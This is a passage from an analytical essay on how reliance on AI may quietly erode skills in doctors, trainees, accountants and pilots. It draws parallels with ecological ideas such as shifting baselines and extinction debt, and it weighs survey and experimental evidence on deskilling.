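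Doctors seem to worry more about trainees losing skills to AI than about losing their own. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). According to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 70 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about loss of skills among medical students and newly qualified doctors in training. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 28 per cent were concerned about losing their own.

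This could mean that doctors don't notice their own decline. But respondents had typically practised for 20 years, so many may be right that the danger is greater for beginners. Early-career doctors were somewhat more worried about themselves (35 per cent). The wording of the question probably matters too, since 77 per cent of American physicians in another survey, cited by Scientific American, worried about losing their skills through reliance on AI.

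People can also learn to notice what they are handing over to AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people either practised fractions with an AI assistant, which they could ask for complete answers, or joined a comparison group without AI. Some of those with the assistant got regular messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer in a later test without AI by about 50 per cent. Points for working independently had no detectable effect.

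The experiment tested one simple skill over a short period, but it suggests that this kind of unawareness is easier to correct than ignorance of wildlife. A chatbot can record every request for help, whereas nobody has a record of the birds a person no longer sees.

Other people may notice poor work even when the person responsible does not. Lovett cites a survey in which 40 per cent of full-time employees had received flawed AI-generated material in the previous month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. But in another survey, 60 per cent of respondents trusted AI's output enough not to check it routinely.

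### Trainees who never knew the old way

In year 17, everyone in the radiology department has learned to read scans with the software. They have no reason to think 75 cancers in 100 is a low score, if they even know the score. This is a shifting baseline like that of the youngest woman on the lapwing island, and it can arise even if none of the older specialists lose any skill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, argues that deskilling is the easiest of the three problems to detect, because earlier tests show the person used to be competent. Researchers could spot a possible decline among the Polish colonoscopy doctors for the same reason. A trainee who has always used AI has no pre-AI score, so an examiner would have to test her without AI on the same scans as trainees from before the software arrived and compare the results.

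The hospital has an advantage over the island because the old and new generations work side by side. Until year 17, at least one specialist who learned the old way can still tell a trainee that she should have spotted a shadow herself. The AMA survey suggests that many older doctors already see the danger. If most of them worry about today's trainees, the profession's baseline has not yet shifted.

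But witnesses don't always pass on what they know, as the interviews with fishers in the Gulf of California showed. Older specialists may also lose some of their own skill while using the software, which would make them poor judges of what a trainee lacks. The team leader at the accounting firm understood how much his staff had forgotten only after the program was gone.

The effects of training fewer people may also take a long time to appear. Lovett calculates that if firms stopped hiring beginners in 2023, experienced workers might not become scarce until between 2030 and 2045, because the experienced workers available until then would have trained before hiring stopped. The closest parallel in ecology is extinction debt, where species die out long after the habitat loss that caused their decline. The shortage of workers depends on whether firms keep avoiding beginners, and remote work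 may account for part of the fall in hiring so far.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) expects the gap to stay hidden until a firm meets a new kind of problem that nobody there has learned to judge. An organisation could look for the gap sooner. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests keeping AI away from trainees until they have mastered the basics, then testing their skills repeatedly, which would allow each new doctor's later results to be compared with her own baseline.

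### What employers count

Governments publish employment and wage figures every month, and hospitals record how many patients they treat, but few organisations measure what their staff could do without AI. The radiology department would report 94 cancers found in every 100, year after year, and its managers could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) finds the same problem on a larger scale. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people ask for and get, but not whether they could have done the work alone. Experiments test that directly, but the ones Fan reviews had at most about a thousand participants. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, she found no large study that tracked both people's use of AI and the same people's later performance without it.

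Better evidence comes from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kind of problem it could solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were learning more. The data don't prove that ChatGPT caused either change in scores, but they show how a measure of assisted work can rise while ability falls.

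A single skill is much easier to measure than biodiversity. A radiology department could keep a hundred old scans with known cancers and have its specialists read them once a year with the AI software switched off. If the number of cancers they found fell from 90 to 75, the department would probably notice, because the test would use the same unit each time. Different skills are harder to add up. A radiologist's ability to read scans, a judge's independence and a programmer's ability to find errors have no common unit, just as a beetle and a peat bog have none.

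An average can also hide a loss of variety. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues suggesting that people who work with AI can unknowingly lose knowledge that the AI lacks. If twelve radiologists all came to have the same knowledge as the software and little else, each might score as well as before, but they would be less likely to catch one another's mistakes. Their average score would not show this, just as the average count did not show the loss of birds on the four islands.

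However, better measurement might not show a loss. In one supervised experiment that Fan reviews, access to an AI assistant raised people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, people who practised empathic communication with an AI coach improved by nearly one standard deviation. But on a surprise test after 45 days, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

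Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is reducing skills across the population. Biodiversity is different because scientists know that many species are declining and can ask why the public pays so little attention. The public's lack of alarm about AI may be partly due to the lack of evidence.

### Do incidents draw attention to slow losses?

Aviation shows that an accident can make people notice a gradual loss of skill. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The crash became a standard example in the debate over whether pilots still got enough practice flying by hand.

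Relying on automation may harm pilots' thinking more than their ability to operate the controls. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had learned to fly manually but then relied on automation for most of their careers. Their handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact, while they did much worse at keeping track of where the plane was, thinking ahead and recognising failed instruments. After a rise in near misses and other signs of declining manual skills, the American aviation regulator recommended that pilots regularly fly by hand.

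Losses are unusually easy to notice in aviation, because planes carry recorders and investigators publish what they find. In the radiology department, a software failure would probably attract little notice. Suppose the software is down for one day, and that day's scans contain four cancers. In year 17 the specialists would find three of them on average, while their predecessors would have found 3.6. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance, and a missed cancer might not come to light for months.

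Many AI incidents also provide little evidence about gradual losses. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers after they submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. This showed that a chatbot could be wrong and that two lawyers had failed to check its work. It was not evidence that lawyers in general were getting worse at research, just as the killing of Cecil the lion was not evidence that lions were declining.

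Nobody seems to have counted how much news coverage goes to AI incidents and how much to slow losses from AI, so it is unclear whether one takes attention from the other. Earlier research found that Covid-19 took attention away from climate change, but that growing climate coverage did not reduce biodiversity's share of the news. Researchers could check whether articles about deskilling become rarer or more common in the weeks after a major AI incident.

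The evidence about researchers' attention is better. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, it found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. It found none on deskilling in any year it examined. The documents that AI companies publish with their models also covered subjects such as hate speech, weapons and cybersecurity much more than these harms. The paper suggests several reasons, including regulation, commercial interests and the fact that harmful text is easier to identify than a slow change in its readers.

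The keyword search, like the newspaper searches for "biodiversity", can miss relevant work that uses other words. Several of the studies of skill described above also come from education or psychology, whose researchers often publish elsewhere. The result shows only that technical AI researchers have neglected deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the media and other academics have given it considerable attention. Scientific American, for example, reported on studies of deskilling among doctors and programmers under the heading "Early results are in—and they’re not good".

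### Who decides to hand over the work?

A few companies build the most widely used AI models, but thousands of employers and many millions of users decide how to use them. In the radiology department, the manufacturer sells the software, the managers buy it, the specialists supervise the trainees, and a professional body sets the exams. Each could expect one of the others to make sure trainees learn to read scans on their own.

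Something like this happened at the accounting firm. The managers made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge of the tax rules current, and encouraged the others to attend training but didn't require it. Some of the accountants saw little need to learn what the software already handled, although they were legally responsible for the results. That employee left soon after the managers dropped the software. When the accountants asked for a replacement, managers told them they ought to have these skills themselves.

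Competition makes it harder for any one employer to act. Lovett points out that a firm that stops training beginners keeps all the savings, while every firm that might later need an expert shares the cost. This would be a problem even if everyone knew about it, so it explains inaction better than it explains inattention. The same was true of shared responsibility in the seizure experiment.

Responsibility for AI is also less scattered than responsibility for wildlife. Journalists and politicians can question the heads of a few well-known AI companies, whereas nobody speaks for all the farmers, loggers and fishers who affect wild species. The AI companies could also change how millions of people use AI. According to Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already have learning modes that ask guiding questions. But students can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot, and Chalkidis and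 Søgaard see no obvious commercial reason for companies to encourage people to use their products less.

Some professions have organisations whose job is to protect standards. Lovett expects medicine and engineering to lose expertise more slowly than software development or financial analysis, because regulators demand supervised practice and mistakes can kill. The radiology department may therefore be fairly safe. A marketing agency with no exams or professional body could lose as much skill, and nobody would have a duty to check.

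### Where the comparison breaks down

People can object to what they are losing, whereas wildlife depends on conservationists to speak on its behalf. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. In the AMA survey, 85 per cent of doctors said they want a say in how their practices adopt AI.

But people mostly organise to defend their jobs and pay, which are already easy to see. A radiologist who never learned to work without AI has no obvious grievance, especially if she is well paid and her patients do well. A graduate who can't find a job may be angry but have no colleagues to strike with. Protest and voting are therefore likely to draw public attention to lost jobs much sooner than to lost skills.

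General interest in AI may make it easier for these losses to get news coverage. A biologist with a new study of mussels has to persuade an editor that mussels matter, but an editor can easily see the news value of a study showing that AI makes doctors worse at finding tumours. Doctors are also already worried about deskilling, although the evidence for it is still thin. In the AMA survey, 88 per cent had at least some concern about it. By contrast, scientists had documented the decline of many species long before much of the public heard about it.

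Many lost skills can also come back. The accountants relearned fixed assets by working through the figures in spreadsheets, though it was slow and unpleasant. Even in year 17, the radiologists could learn to work alone from textbooks, old scans and colleagues at other hospitals. A skill lost in one department is like a bird that has disappeared from one valley and could return from the next. The skill would be much harder to recover if every hospital had changed at once and nobody had kept the old scans, and patients might suffer while doctors learned.

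Finally, people often have good reasons for handing work to machines. Communications of the ACM lists earlier examples, such as scribes who lost their work to the printing press, and few people now want to copy books by hand. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that even at the accounting firm, one manager considered the program highly beneficial. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* cites a growing number of studies in which doctors with AI perform better than doctors without it.

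The invented department shows how strong this argument can be. Its specialists found 90 cancers in 100 before the hospital bought the software, and they find 94 with it. In year 17 they find only 75 when the software fails, but it would have to be out of action for more than a fifth of scans before patients were worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. If it fails less often than that, the hospital may be right not to worry much about the lost skill.

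That calculation assumes that the newer specialists do as well with the software as the older ones did. Lovett argues that people can catch a machine's less obvious errors only if they know the subject well. Suppose the software finds 88 cancers by itself and the older specialists spot six that it misses. If the newer specialists, who trained with the software, spot only two, the department finds 90, the same as before it bought the software. Anyone comparing those two totals would see no decline, although the department would have lost everything it had gained and would now depend on the software.
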